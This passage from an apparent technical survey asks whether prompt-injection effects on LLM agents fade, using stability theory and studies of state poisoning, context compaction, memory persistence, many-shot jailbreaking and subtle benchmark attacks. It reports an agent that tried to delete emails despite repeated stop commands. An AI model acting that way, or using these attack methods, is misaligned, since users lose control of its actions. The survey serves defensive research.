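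x(t+1) = 0.9 x(t) + 0.1 (r + w(t)).

With r = 1 and no injection, the state approaches 1 from any starting point and stays there. A single injection of −2 pushes it down to 0.8, but after 50 more steps it is only about 0.001 from 1. The system contracts towards behaviour that depends on r, so only the effect of the injection fades. Incremental ISS allows this because it compares runs with and without the injection, and r is the same in both, so it cancels.

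The argument assumes that the attacker cannot repeat the injection as often as the software repeats the instruction. If an injection of −2 arrives at every tenth step, the state ends up cycling between about 0.69 and 0.88. If it arrives at every step, the state approaches −1, the opposite of what the user asked for. A web page that the agent rereads at each turn could repeat the injection that often, and so could a note that the agent saved to its memory.

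The trusted channel must also be separate. The software has to know which text to repeat, and an attacker must not be able to write to that channel.

Even then, repeating the instructions preserves only the instructions. The email assistant reads the invoices once, and a contracting memory loses their contents as fast as it loses the injection. If the assistant rereads the mailbox to recover the invoices, it also rereads the stranger's message.

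### Forcing a model to forget

In Mamba, each token helps set how much of the memory survives, so contraction can help an attacker, who may be able to erase the user's text at a chosen time instead of waiting for it to fade. Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester (2026), in *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models*, showed that short inputs can make the recurrence contract strongly and overwrite earlier content. If each token in such an input leaves at most 30% of the old state, five tokens leave at most about 0.24%.

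Their proof shows that what the new input adds can become larger than what is left of the old state. Later layers might still amplify that small remainder and keep the old information readable, so the damage to answers has to be measured separately.

RoBench-25, a benchmark built for this purpose, uses 120 abstracts of recent machine-learning papers and has two true-or-false questions about each. The model reads a target abstract, an attack text, up to six unrelated abstracts, and then the questions. The skill score is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect answers. The table compares each model's score without an attack to its scores under seven attack texts.

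| Model | Design | No attack | Average under attack | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-2.8b | State-space | 0.242 | 0.091 | 0.017 |
| Mamba-2-2.7b* | State-space | 0.117 | 0.133 | 0.058 |
| Pythia-2.8b | Transformer | 0.033 | 0.053 | 0.004 |
| SmolLM3-3B | Transformer | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.983 |
| Jamba-1.7-Mini | Hybrid | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.992 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano* | Hybrid | 0.892 | 0.926 | 0.683 |

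*Tested with a reminder before the questions.

Mamba-2.8b lost 62% of its skill score on average. The score was low to begin with, so this meant a fall from about 62% correct answers to about 55%, where guessing gives 50%. Five of the seven texts caused a statistically significant drop. Mamba-2 showed no consistent drop with these texts, but a targeted search found others that reduced its score to zero.

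The comparison with transformers is less clear than the table suggests. Pythia has the same size and training data as Mamba-2.8b, but its accuracy was already close to chance and had little room to fall. SmolLM3 was unharmed, but its developers had trained it to follow instructions, and Le Mercier and colleagues knew of no comparable Mamba model with such training. They therefore base their claim that the weakness is architectural mainly on the mechanism. But the mechanism doesn't fully explain the damage, because most of the texts they optimised to overwrite the first layer's memory harmed the answers less than the seven texts in the table did.

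Hybrids combine state-space layers with attention, which can access text that the recurrent memory has lost. Jamba, a hybrid, withstood all seven texts. An optimised text reduced its score to zero, but the same text did so to the transformer Pythia, so recurrent memory need not be the cause. In a separate test of prompt injection, placing similar text before the injected instruction raised the attack's success score on Jamba from 0.49 to 0.74. The score rose from 0.40 to 0.51 on an 8-billion-parameter Llama transformer and fell from 0.27 to 0.17 on a 70-billion-parameter one. The larger increase on Jamba fits the idea of a poisoned memory, but the models also differ in training.

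A reminder just before the questions reduced Mamba-2.8b's average loss from 62% to about 40%. The reminder named the target abstract without repeating its content, so it could only help the model use information it still retained. The benchmark tests memory for facts, and the study did not measure whether a poisoned agent breaks rules it received earlier.

### Transformers and compressed contexts

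A pure transformer keeps both the instruction and the injection for as long as both stay in its context. Long sessions eventually fill the context, and many agents then compact it. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) describes how the agent summarises its state or selects part of it, so that the model doesn't receive the discarded content in later steps. Unlike contraction, which shrinks all old content at the same rate, compaction selects by content, so it can drop the instruction and keep the injection.

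In February 2026, Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, asked an OpenClaw agent to suggest emails to delete and to wait for approval. Her inbox was large enough to trigger compaction. "During the compaction, it lost my original instruction," Yue wrote in a post quoted on developer Simon Willison's blog. The agent tried to delete emails despite repeated commands to stop, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542*.

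*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the situation in 100 simulated sessions. The agent never deleted anything without approval before compaction, but it did in 30 sessions afterwards. In 28 of those, the summary had dropped the user's condition. Restating the condition once reduced the number of sessions with unapproved deletions to 13. In a broader test, the summaries kept only 17% of such conditions on average. When a small model copied the conditions from the user's messages into a separate list, more than 90% survived.

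*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested seven models on tasks with a standing rule, such as a ban on emailing people outside the company, followed by a request to break it. No model broke a rule while the full context was available. After one compaction, the models broke the rule in 30% of trials. The rate reached 78% after four rounds of compaction. For five of the models, another LLM checked the summaries. Those models broke the rule in 38% of trials where the summary had dropped it, and in none where the summary had kept it.

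The model that writes the summary can matter more than the one that acts on it. With GLM-5.1 as the agent, Chen found violations in 7% of trials when GLM-5.1 also wrote the summary and in 53% when DeepSeek-V4 wrote it. An attacker can also plant text that influences the summariser. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completely resisted a standard attack of this kind, but the most effective of several variants led to violations in 65% of trials.

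Restoring the rule word for word after every compaction returned the violation rate to zero. This is a practical use of the repeated trusted instruction, and it depends on a separate channel. When an attacker posed as the agent's operator in recent text and claimed to cancel the rule, violations rose to 17%. Rules in a system message that the software preserved did not decay. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted*, propose storing critical rules as signed records and checking each critical action against them. The rules would then be part of how the system operates, so they would not fade with the agent's memory.

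### When a summary changes what the agent may do

Compaction can also give an injection more authority. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) studies authorisers, programs that decide from the user's request which actions an agent may take. One authoriser, Progent, reads the request from the latest user message. Claude Code and Codex, two widely used coding agents, put the summary in that position in all 1,108 automatic compactions recorded in the study. An authoriser that reads the latest user message then treats everything in the summary as the user's words, including text from strangers.

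In one experiment, the user gave their landlord's account number and asked the agent what a notice said. The notice, written by an attacker, listed a different account as plain data. After compaction, the user asked the agent to pay the rent. Progent's policy, written from the summary, permitted a payment to the attacker's account in 290 of 320 cases (91%). When a stronger model wrote the policy, the figure was 59%. Policies based on the user's own messages never permitted that payment. In another test, an agent under the summary-based policy completed the transfer to the attacker in 33 of 80 episodes.

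The summarisers were good at recognising injected instructions. Two recent models flagged 219 of the 220 that their summaries kept, but they left most false account numbers unflagged. Fei and colleagues prove that this weakness has no general cure in the text itself. Let p be the probability that a system accepts a value from a genuine record, and q the probability that it accepts one from a forged record. If the system sees only text, then

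p − q ≤ the total variation distance between genuine and forged texts.

If an attacker can imitate genuine records perfectly, the distance is zero, and the system accepts forgeries exactly as often as genuine records.

In their solution, the agent reads the summary, while the authoriser receives the user's messages unchanged, each with a cryptographic tag that the software attached on arrival. If a message is missing, altered or out of order, the authoriser permits nothing. In 40 attacked episodes, no attacker's action succeeded while the agent worked from the summary. The agent completed 13 or 19 of the user's tasks, depending on where the software placed the summary, compared with 27 without compaction.

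This protects an account number that the user has stated, but it does not help the email assistant decide which of two supplier account numbers in the mail is genuine. The software would have to authenticate the sender to determine that.

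## Do language models settle or diverge when run in a loop?

Nobody has proved that a full-size language model contracts. An agent might still recover from an injection in practice, because old text eventually drops out of its limited context and random sampling can make the effects of two different histories harder to distinguish. Probability theory has a standard way to describe both effects.

### A language model as a Markov chain

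A Markov chain is a random process whose next state depends only on its current one. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) showed that every language model with a finite vocabulary and a finite context window is a Markov chain. The state is the text in the window. At each step, the model samples a token and the software appends it, dropping the oldest token once the window is full. With T possible tokens and a window of K tokens, there are roughly T^K states.

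If every token always has some chance of coming next, the model can get from any full window to any other in K steps by writing out the new one. The chain then has a single stationary distribution, a fixed set of long-run probabilities that it approaches from every starting text. Suppose one copy of the email assistant has read the stranger's message and another has not, and both keep writing with no further input. Eventually both would have the same chance of containing any given text. If we treat the probability distribution over texts as the state, the effect of the starting point fades, as ISS requires.

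The condition can fail in ordinary use. For simple models that read only the last few tokens, *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) requires that every context be reachable from every other and that the chain not cycle with a fixed period. A model that always picks its most probable token does not meet this condition. It moves through a finite set of contexts without randomness, so it ends in a repeating loop, and different starts can lead to different loops. Many systems also discard improbable tokens before sampling, which can make some contexts unreachable.

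Even when the condition holds, the guaranteed pace is far too slow to use. Zekri and colleagues prove that after n steps, the probability of any given text differs from its long-run value by at most

(1 − 2ε)^(n/K − 1), with n/K rounded down,

where ε is the smallest probability of getting from one full window to another in K steps. The probabilities of reaching the T^K full windows add up to 1, so ε is at most 1/T^K. For a vocabulary of 50,000 and a window of only 1,000 tokens, the bound takes more than 10^4,698 windows of text to fall to about a third.

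In a real chain, the effect of the starting state may fade much faster than this. Zekri and colleagues trained a tiny model with a two-token vocabulary and a three-token context window, and varied its temperature. The software divides the token scores by the temperature before turning them into probabilities, so a higher temperature makes the choice of token more random. The chain reached its stationary distribution in about 300 steps at temperature 1 and in 30 at temperature 2. At temperature 0.2, it had not reached it after a million steps.

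Raising the temperature of a full-size model would not give a useful guarantee. Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Transformers*, use a sharper argument for the most recent part of a context. Applied to a whole window, it shows that the total variation distance between two runs shrinks by at least the factor

1 − e^(−2BK/τ)

per window, where τ is the temperature and all token scores lie between −B and B. With B = 10, K = 1,000 and τ = 1, this factor differs from 1 by e^(−20,000). To guarantee that the distance falls by about a third per window, τ would have to be around 20,000. At that temperature the most probable token is at most 0.1% likelier than the least probable one, so the model writes random tokens.

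The stationary distribution also does not depend on the prompt, so an agent that had converged to it would no longer be affected by the user's request either.

### Temperature and an unlimited context

Blumer and colleagues then studied transformers that keep their whole history in context. The models can have any fixed number of layers, provided that their internal values stay bounded and no component amplifies differences between its inputs without limit. Each such model has a threshold temperature above which the statistics of the stored history converge to the same limit for every prompt.

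Their simplest example has two tokens and gives equal attention to the whole history. Let x be the share of token 1 in the history minus the share of token 2. In the long run, x follows

dx/ds = tanh(ax/τ) − x,

where a measures how strongly the model repeats what it has already written, and s is the logarithm of the number of tokens so far. If τ is above a, x goes to zero from every start. If τ is below a, zero becomes unstable and two attracting states appear. With a = 2τ they lie at about 0.96 and −0.96, so one token ends up making up 98% of the history. The starting text affects which one wins, so a few injected tokens near the beginning could change the outcome for good.

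Convergence is slow even above the threshold because it proceeds with the logarithm of time. With a = τ/2, a small deviation shrinks in proportion to 1/√t, where t is the length of the history. Halving the deviation takes another 3,000 tokens after the first 1,000, and another 3 million after the first million. Incremental ISS requires a single function β that decays to zero and bounds the deviation for all starting states. No such function exists here, because the time needed to halve a deviation grows without limit as the history gets longer. A transformer with an unlimited context can therefore converge, at least in this approximation, without meeting the definition of incremental ISS.

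No single temperature makes every transformer converge. Blumer and colleagues constructed a model with three tokens arranged in a circle, in which each token becomes less likely as the next one becomes more common. The tokens' shares cycle without settling. Multiplying the model's output weights by any given temperature cancels that temperature's effect, so a non-converging model exists at every temperature. A defender would have to find the temperature threshold for the particular model in use.

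### Chaos in continuous feedback

Some recent methods don't choose a token before feeding a model's output back. They average the embeddings of all tokens, weighted by their probabilities, and use the result as the next input. *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (Jones, 2026) analyses such loops in models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Jones kept the prompt fixed and fed back a single vector, so the system had a continuous state and no randomness, and its derivatives could be computed.

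The loop provably contracts when the temperature exceeds

¼ × D² × L,

where D is the largest distance between two token embeddings and L is the largest factor by which the network stretches a small change in the fed-back vector. A high temperature helps because the probabilities, and with them the average, then react less to changes in the scores. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, D is 1.21, and the stretching factors that Jones observed put this threshold at 2,700 or more.

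Near ordinary temperatures the loop can be chaotic, meaning that nearby states move apart on average while all states stay within a bounded region. In four long sweeps, Jones found chaos only at temperatures between about 0.6 and 1.9, and at some settings in that range the model repeated a fixed text instead. Changing the temperature alone produced chaos in 11 of 14 models. In other experiments, Jones steered the models by adding a small fixed vector to their hidden states.

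Jones proved that, at one setting of temperature and steering, a two-step loop and a three-step loop both attract nearby states. The proof uses interval arithmetic, which accounts for every possible rounding error. In a similar case, at a temperature of about 0.7, the model repeated "is it" from one starting vector and began paragraph after paragraph with "The existence" from another.

These results do not show that deployed agents are chaotic because, as Jones points out, ordinary sampled generation with a growing context is a different system. Jones also tested whether chaos in the continuous loop was linked to errors in ordinary answers to 4,000 multiplication problems. After accounting for problem difficulty, prompts whose loop was chaotic led to no more errors than other prompts. The proof does establish that a trained transformer, at a normal temperature, can have more than one stable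 behaviour under identical inputs.

### Does drift reach an equilibrium?

The closest thing to an ISS bound for conversations with real models comes from Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*. At each turn they compared the next-token probabilities of a test model with those of GPT-4.1, which served as the reference for behaviour that keeps to the goal. Their measure of drift, D(t), is the KL divergence between the two, which is zero when the models agree. They propose that

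|D(t) − D\*| ≤ λ^t |D(0) − D\*| + (ε − δ)/(1 − λ),

where D\* is an equilibrium, λ lies between 0 and 1, ε limits the random disturbance per turn, and δ is the average strength of corrections such as reminders. Without corrections, this has the form of ISS with gain 1/(1 − λ).

The formula can be false when corrections are applied. For example, with λ = 0.5, ε = 1 and δ = 2, the right side approaches −2 after many turns, but a distance cannot be negative. A constant correction should lower the equilibrium, here by δ/(1 − λ) = 4, and leave the random variation around it at up to ε/(1 − λ) = 2. The proof also assumes that λ exists, which an ISS proof has to establish. Dongre and colleagues call the inequality interpretive and do not claim that it describes all LLMs.

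The experiments tested the idea on two tasks. In one, a model rewrote a passage for eight turns under fixed rules, such as exactly three bullet points in a formal academic tone, while the user made increasingly strong requests for a casual style. Reminders of the rules came at turns 3 and 6. In the other, models played customers of a shop or an airline in conversations of about ten turns, with reminders of the customer's goal at turns 4 and 7. The test models were Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2-7B.

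Drift fluctuated but did not keep growing, which is evidence against rapid, unlimited growth over ten turns of ordinary conversation. In the customer task, reminders lowered the average divergence by 6% to 12%, depending on the model. They also raised another LLM's ratings of how well the model kept to the goal from 2.7–2.9 to 3.3–3.4 out of 5.

To estimate the equilibrium, Dongre and colleagues fitted a straight line to the change in drift from one turn to the next:

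D(t+1) − D(t) = a + b D(t) + noise.

They interpreted a negative slope b as a restoring force and took −a/b as the equilibrium. Under this model, each turn multiplies any deviation from equilibrium by 1 + b, so it shrinks only if b is between −2 and 0.

| Model | Reminders | Slope b | Multiplier 1 + b | Estimated equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | No | −0.957 | 0.043 | 1.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | −1.250 | −0.250 | 0.6 |
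| Llama-3.1-70B | No | −1.049 | −0.049 | 14.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Yes | −1.007 | −0.007 | 15.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | No | −1.432 | −0.432 | 20.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Yes | −2.444 | −1.444 | 17.6 |

Dongre and colleagues highlight that the estimated equilibrium for Llama-3.1-8B fell from 20.4 to 17.6 with reminders. But the fitted line has a multiplier of −1.444, so the lower equilibrium is unstable: a deviation of 1 from it becomes −1.4, then 2.1, then −3.0. For Llama-3.1-70B, the estimate rose with reminders, although the paper describes a consistent downward shift.

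A negative slope is also weak evidence of a restoring force, because independent noise can produce the same result. Suppose the measured drift at each turn is 15 plus independent noise. After a reading of 18, the next reading averages 15, a change of −3, and after a reading of 12 the average change is +3. The slope is −1 although nothing pulls the model back. Three of the six fitted slopes are within 0.05 of −1. If an injection had permanently raised the drift from 5 to 15, a regression on the later turns would still give a slope of −1.

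The measure D does not isolate the effect of an attack. An 8-billion-parameter model differs from GPT-4.1 even without an attack, and both models read the same history, so an injection that misled them equally would leave D at zero. The requests for a casual style were not injections, and they continued until the end, so the experiment could not show whether a model recovers once its inputs return to normal.

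### Several places to settle

Other experiments suggest that the prompt can affect whether a loop settles. Tacheny (2025), in *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, gave one 8-billion-parameter model a sentence about music and fed each output back as the next input, 50 times. When told to make the sentence more fluent, the model produced successive versions that stayed similar, scoring 0.82 to 0.95 on a scale where 1 means the same meaning. When told to summarise the sentence and negate its main idea, it produced versions that mostly scored 0.2 to 0.6 and formed no stable cluster.

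Tacheny calls the paraphrasing loop contractive because its outputs end up in one cluster. In control theory, contraction means that runs from different starting points move closer together, which a loop can fail to do even if each run stays in a cluster. For example, if a loop copied its input exactly, each run's outputs would be identical, but runs started from two different sentences would never get closer. The experiment used only one starting sentence, so it could not test whether different runs converge.

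It does show that the same model can behave very differently under different prompts. A contraction factor measured for an agent therefore depends on both the model and its instructions. An injection is an attempt to replace those instructions, so it can change the factor. If hostile text turned a paraphrasing loop into a negating one, a bound derived for paraphrasing would no longer apply.

Carson and Reisizadeh (2025), in *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning*, came closer to an attack. They had Llama-2-70B and Gemma-7B write chains of reasoning of about 50 sentences on topics such as vaccination and conspiracy theories. Some chains began from neutral questions and continued undisturbed, while others contained misleading prompts at fixed points. After each sentence, the researchers asked whether a certain false claim was true and computed a belief score,

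P(true) / (P(true) + P(false)).

Most chains ended near 0 or near 1, with few in between. Some resisted the misleading prompts at first and then changed abruptly.

A switching model of the hidden states places the system in one of three regimes at each sentence (factual, transitional or misinformed), each with its own linear update rule. Misleading prompts raised the chance of entering the misinformed regime, whose rule pulled the state towards high belief scores. For Llama-2-70B, the switching model predicted which side a chain would end on with 88% accuracy, compared with 55% for a single linear rule. A single contracting linear rule has only one resting point, so it cannot represent two stable outcomes.

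The study does not show how long the effect lasts after an attack ends. The misleading prompts were repeated and presumably stayed in the context, and the neutral chains came from different questions, so the two groups differed by more than one message. Using three regimes is also a modelling choice, though the two-sided pattern of belief scores supports it.

How long an injection lasts also depends on its content. Wang (2026), in *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems*, injected preferences, instructions, personas and false facts into agents and checked their answers over ten turns. In ten runs per type on Llama-3.1-8B, the preferences and instructions still affected every answer at turn 10. The share of runs showing the persona fell from 90% to 10%. Llama corrected the false facts in every run, but two Qwen models kept repeating them. Some of Wang's injection methods,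 such as adding text to the system prompt, can make the model reread the content at every turn, so the persistence may not come from the model's internal state.

These differences mean that the bound's β cannot depend only on the length of the injected text. The effects of two messages of the same length may fade at very different rates, and β has to cover the slower one. If some preferences never fade, no valid β exists under that measure.

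Long-term memory can carry an injection past the end of a conversation. Leong (2026), in *Injection-Execution Dissociation*, tested 29 hosted model endpoints with simulated tools. An agent read a document containing an attacker's instruction and could save the instruction to memory. The software then erased the conversation, ran two unrelated sessions and gave the agent a routine task in a fourth session. Seven endpoints carried out the stored instruction in at least nine of ten runs, and another eleven did so less often.

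A model could store an instruction without acting on it. Three of the models never carried it out in 40 runs each, but they also sent almost no email in that task. When Leong changed the task to require sending a message, all three carried out the instruction in some runs, one of them in 20 of 20. Input-to-output stability allows for this kind of delayed effect.

### What a second stable regime rules out

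Suppose two runs receive identical inputs, but one has settled into a two-step loop and the other into a three-step loop, as in Jones's proof. The distance between them repeats every six steps. If the system contracted with factor c, that distance would shrink to at most c^6 times its value over those six steps, which is impossible unless it is zero. Changing how distance is measured does not help, because the two loops remain separate. Global incremental ISS fails for the same reason, since its β term requires the distance between any two runs with identical inputs to shrink to zero. The drift bound with a trivial gain still holds, but it allows the largest possible deviation.

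A local bound may still hold near one of the regimes. The function in the two-token example gives a simple test case:

x(t+1) = tanh(2x(t)) + u(t).

Without disturbances, x settles at about 0.96 or −0.96. If the clean run is at rest at 0.96, a single push of −0.9 takes the state to 0.06, and it then returns to 0.96, so the final drift is zero. A single push of −1, which is 11% stronger, takes the state to −0.04, and it then settles at −0.96, for a final drift of 1.92.

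As long as x stays above 0.6, the function multiplies distances by at most 0.61. If no disturbance exceeds 0.13, the drift is at most 0.13/(1 − 0.61) = 0.33. The state never falls below 0.62, so the calculation remains valid. In general, if contraction holds only within a distance R of the clean run, the usual bound L d/(1 − c) applies when the disturbances are small enough that the bound is at most R.

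The smallest disturbance in text is a whole token, and one email may already push an agent out of the region where a local stability theorem applies. The theorem would then be true but cover no attack. Whether real injections have a threshold size below which the theorem applies depends on how their effect varies with size.

Sampling weakens the impossibility argument, because a random event can carry the agent from one regime to another. Suppose the agent switches between two regimes with probability p at each step. The difference between two probability distributions over the regimes then shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2p per step. With p = 0.001, this factor is 0.998, so the difference takes about 350 steps to halve and the gain is 500 L. Because total variation distance never exceeds 1, this Markov chain contracts too slowly for the bound to be useful unless an injection changes the probabilities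 by less than 0.002 at each step.

### A test with paired runs

The definition of incremental ISS suggests a direct experiment in which two copies of an agent start with the same context, long-term memory and environment. One copy receives a single injected message and the other receives a harmless message in its place, then both receive the same inputs for the rest of the run. The experimenter records the distance between the copies at every later step and whether the attack succeeded.

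The copies should also share their randomness. One way is to draw a number between 0 and 1 for each token and use it in both runs. Suppose each copy pays either an old account or a new one, and the clean copy picks the old account with probability 0.60 and the attacked copy with probability 0.55. Both copies pay the old account if the draw is below 0.55 and the new one if it is above 0.60. They differ only when the draw falls in between, which happens in 5% of pairs. With independent draws, 49% would differ, mostly by chance. The software should restart the sequence of draws at every turn, because otherwise one extra word in a reply would shift all later draws.

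Apart from sampling error, the share of pairs in different states is at least the total variation distance between the two distributions, no matter how the experimenter pairs the draws. So if the pairs converge, the distributions do too. The distributions may have converged even if the pairs stay apart, and the experimenter then has to compare the distributions over many runs.

Rounding errors can be mistaken for the effect of an attack. Jones ran 192 chaotic continuous loops twice, changing only how the calculations were batched, and in 190 of them the two runs drifted apart by more than 1%. Of 192 repeating loops, 182 stayed within 1%. Ordinary text generation is less sensitive, but when Qwen2.5-7B always picked its most probable token, changing the batch size still altered 2.3% of its answers to school mathematics problems. Keeping the shapes of the calculations fixed made Jones's repeated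 runs identical. A paired test should also keep these shapes fixed and include pairs of clean runs as a control. Pairs that differ only by a harmless message would show how much the agent reacts to any new text.

Once the copies act differently, their tools return different results. Replaying one recorded set of tool results to both copies measures how the model recovers under identical inputs. Letting each copy use its own live environment also includes the feedback between components, which affects the actual damage. Both tests need later tasks that give a dormant instruction a chance to take effect, and some runs should continue into new sessions. Leong's agents could look harmless until a task called for sending email.

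Suppose the distance between the copies' action probabilities is 0.4 just after the message, then 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05 on the following turns, so the runs are converging with a factor of about 0.5. If a similar new message arrived every turn, the contraction formula would allow a distance of up to 0.4/(1 − 0.5) = 0.8, which is close to the maximum of 1 even though the agent recovers quickly from a single message. If the distance instead stays near 0.4 for hundreds of turns under replayed inputs, the attacked copy has probably entered a different regime or still has the message in its context. Deleting the message from the attacked copy's context and memory, then continuing both runs, would show which explanation is right.

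## Does the effect of an injection grow with its size?

A local stability theorem covers only disturbances below a certain size, so it can protect an agent only if the smallest injections have small effects. The definition of ISS does not guarantee this for text, because a gain that allows the largest possible drift at size 1 is valid for every agent. An informative gain for the email assistant might limit misdirected money to £1 for ten injected tokens and £10 for a hundred.

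The gain has to bound the effect of the most effective text of each size. The average effect of an attack can rise smoothly with size even if the best short attack already does the most damage possible.

### Ten tokens, or one document

In *What's the Magic Word?* (2023), Bhargava, Looi and colleagues treated a language model as a control system and studied which outputs someone can reach by adding a limited number of tokens. They took passages of 8 to 32 tokens from Wikipedia and used a search algorithm to choose up to ten tokens to put in front of each. The search succeeded if a chosen target became the model's most probable next token. They tested Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b and Llama-7b, all from 2023.

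The search could make the model produce the word that actually came next in more than 97% of 5,000 cases. It succeeded at least 85% of the time when the target was one of the 75 tokens that were already most likely. For targets drawn from the whole vocabulary, it succeeded in 46% of cases on Falcon-7b. Among those successes, a target's original rank hardly affected how many extra tokens the search needed. Four or fewer extra tokens were sometimes enough to make one of the least likely tokens the most likely.

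These figures are lower limits, because a failed search does not prove that a target is out of reach. Success became more common as the added text got longer. But when a model always picks its most probable token, changing that token is already the largest possible change in that step's output, and a few added tokens can cause it. So a gain that depends on the injection's length in tokens would have to be close to its maximum below ten tokens, at least for these models and a single output token.

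Bhargava and colleagues also proved a limit on what added tokens can do to one attention layer. Take the layer's output at some position without the added tokens, and keep only the part that points away from the attacker's desired output. If that part is larger than kγ, no k added tokens can produce the desired output, where

γ = e^α σ M / g.

Here σ is the largest factor by which the value matrix stretches a vector, M is the largest size of an added token's vector, α is an upper limit on the attention scores of the added tokens, and g is the sum of e^score over the existing tokens. The limit grows in proportion to k, the number of added tokens, as a useful gain would. Suppose σM = 1 and there are 1,000 existing tokens with scores of zero, so that g = 1,000. With α = 2, ten added tokens can cancel an unwanted part of size at most 0.07. With α = 10, a single added token could cancel an unwanted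 part of size 22. A layer with outputs of size 1 never contains an unwanted part that large, so the theorem excludes nothing. The worst-case scores in GPT-2 and BERT are far higher than 10.

Measuring an injection's size in documents instead of tokens does not reduce the gain. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) tested 11 models on 11 sets of questions. Software looked up documents and passed them to the model. The attacker planted one document meant to make the model answer "Yes" to every question. Once the software retrieved it, nearly every model reliably answered "Yes", and larger models were no safer. The attacker's main obstacle was getting the document retrieved. If one document is enough, the number of corrupted documents cannot predict the effect on such a system.

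### Controlling the model's activations

Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, found a case in which the attacker's influence does grow steadily. Fort let the attacker change the vectors of the first a tokens directly, just after the embedding step, and searched for changes that made the model write a random target text word for word. The longest text that the attacker could force with a 50% success rate was

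t = κ a.

The multiplier κ ranged from 24 in a model with 70 million parameters to 128 in one with 1.4 billion. The multiplier also applied to fractions of a vector. Controlling an eighth of the entries in one of the larger model's vectors was enough to determine about 16 output tokens.

The relationship is proportional, but its slope is far too steep for security. A complete payment instruction might be 30 tokens long, so an attacker who controlled a quarter of one vector in the larger model could dictate it. Distance from the output gave limited protection. In the 70-million-parameter model, the attack was as strong from 100 tokens away as from next to the output, and one vector still determined about eight output tokens after 2,000 tokens of random text.

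Attackers usually control text, not vectors. In the same 70-million-parameter model, Fort's search needed to replace about 12 input tokens to force one chosen output token and 33 to force four. At the same rate, forcing a 30-token payment instruction would take roughly 250. But the targets were random strings, which a model is very unlikely to write. A model trained to follow instructions may need far less text to write an ordinary payment, because the attacker can ask for it. Fort points out that direct control of vectors is realistic mainly in systems that convert images or retrieved documents into vectors before the model receives them.

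Fort measured size by how many numbers the attacker controlled, and did not limit how far each could move. The direction of a change can matter more than either quantity. *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026) tested Qwen3-4B, which followed instructions hidden in retrieved text in 25% of 600 tests. In 44 cases where the model had followed them, the researchers altered its hidden state at one late layer, using the difference between states in which it resisted and states in which it followed the instructions. The model then resisted in 95.5% of those cases. Replacing the state with an average over resistant runs on many topics worked less well, because this mostly changed information about the topic. Two changes of equal size can therefore have very different effects, and a gain has to cover the more harmful one.

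### Adding examples

For one kind of attack, small amounts of text have little effect. In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) filled a model's context with invented conversations in which an assistant complied with harmful requests, then made a new harmful request. On Claude 2.0, five of these conversations had no effect, while 256 worked consistently. The attacker in a jailbreak is the user, but a long document that an agent reads could also contain examples of bad behaviour.

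The average probability of the harmful reply followed a power law in the number of examples n:

−log P = C n^(−α) + K.

*Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) replicated this relationship on Llama-3.1-8B. A smooth curve for log P can look like a sudden jump when plotted as a probability. With C = 100, α = 1 and K = 0, the probability is about two in a billion at 5 examples, 0.7% at 20, 14% at 50 and 68% at 256.

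Ordinary safety training made the harmful reply less likely at the start but did not reduce α. If training doubles C in this example, an attacker needs twice as many examples for the same result. Larger models tended to have a higher α, so attacks on them needed fewer examples. A limit on the length of untrusted text would help against this attack but not against a ten-token instruction.

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, explain the switch as an accumulation of evidence. They gave Llama-3.1-8B up to 128 question-and-answer pairs in the voice of a persona, such as a narcissist, and measured how likely it was to answer the next question in character. They also pushed its hidden states towards the persona with a fixed vector, a technique called activation steering. In their model, examples and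 steering both add to the log-odds of the persona, which are the logarithm of the probability that the persona applies divided by the probability that it does not. In simplified form,

log-odds = b + c N^(1−α) + s,

where b is the model's initial leaning, N is the number of examples and s is the effect of steering. Predictions from the fitted model had an average correlation of 0.98 with Llama's behaviour on data left out of the fit.

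The formula shows why a small disturbance can have a large effect. With b = −8, c = 1 and α = ½, the probability without steering is 1.8% after 16 examples, 27% after 49, 50% after 64 and 98% after 144. Steering with s = 2 raises the probability only from 0.03% to 0.25% when the context contains no examples, but from 27% to 73% after 49 examples.

An ISS gain has to hold in every state the agent can reach, including those close to a switch in behavior. Benign content can bring the agent to such a state. If several genuine emails have already made the assistant fairly confident that a supplier is changing banks, one short forged message might be enough to trigger the payment. A test that always starts from an empty context would miss this.

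### Injections that resemble the task

An attack's size can also be measured by how far its goal is from the user's request. *On Task, Off Track* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces NTBench, a benchmark that tests whether models that resist obvious diversions also resist small changes to a legitimate answer. In one task, the user asks a banking agent to set up a recurring payment of 50 on a certain date. An ordinary benchmark attack tells the agent to change the user's password, while the NTBench attacks tell it to schedule the payment one day later or change the amount to 51.

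For each task, Gong and colleagues gave a language model a correct answer or action and had it write altered versions, along with instructions for producing them. Some versions were incorrect, and others were harmful under criteria based on the usage policies of OpenAI and Anthropic. Automated checks removed versions that were still acceptable. The researchers then inserted each instruction into a document or tool result without disguising it further. They tested every model on the same attacks and counted an attack as successful only if the model did not make the same mistake without it.

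The table shows success rates on tasks such as answering questions, summarising and completing code. The rate for three attempts is the share of tasks in which at least one of three different instructions worked.

| Model | Unrelated goal, 3 attempts | Incorrect answer, 1 attempt | Incorrect answer, 3 attempts | Harmful answer, 3 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
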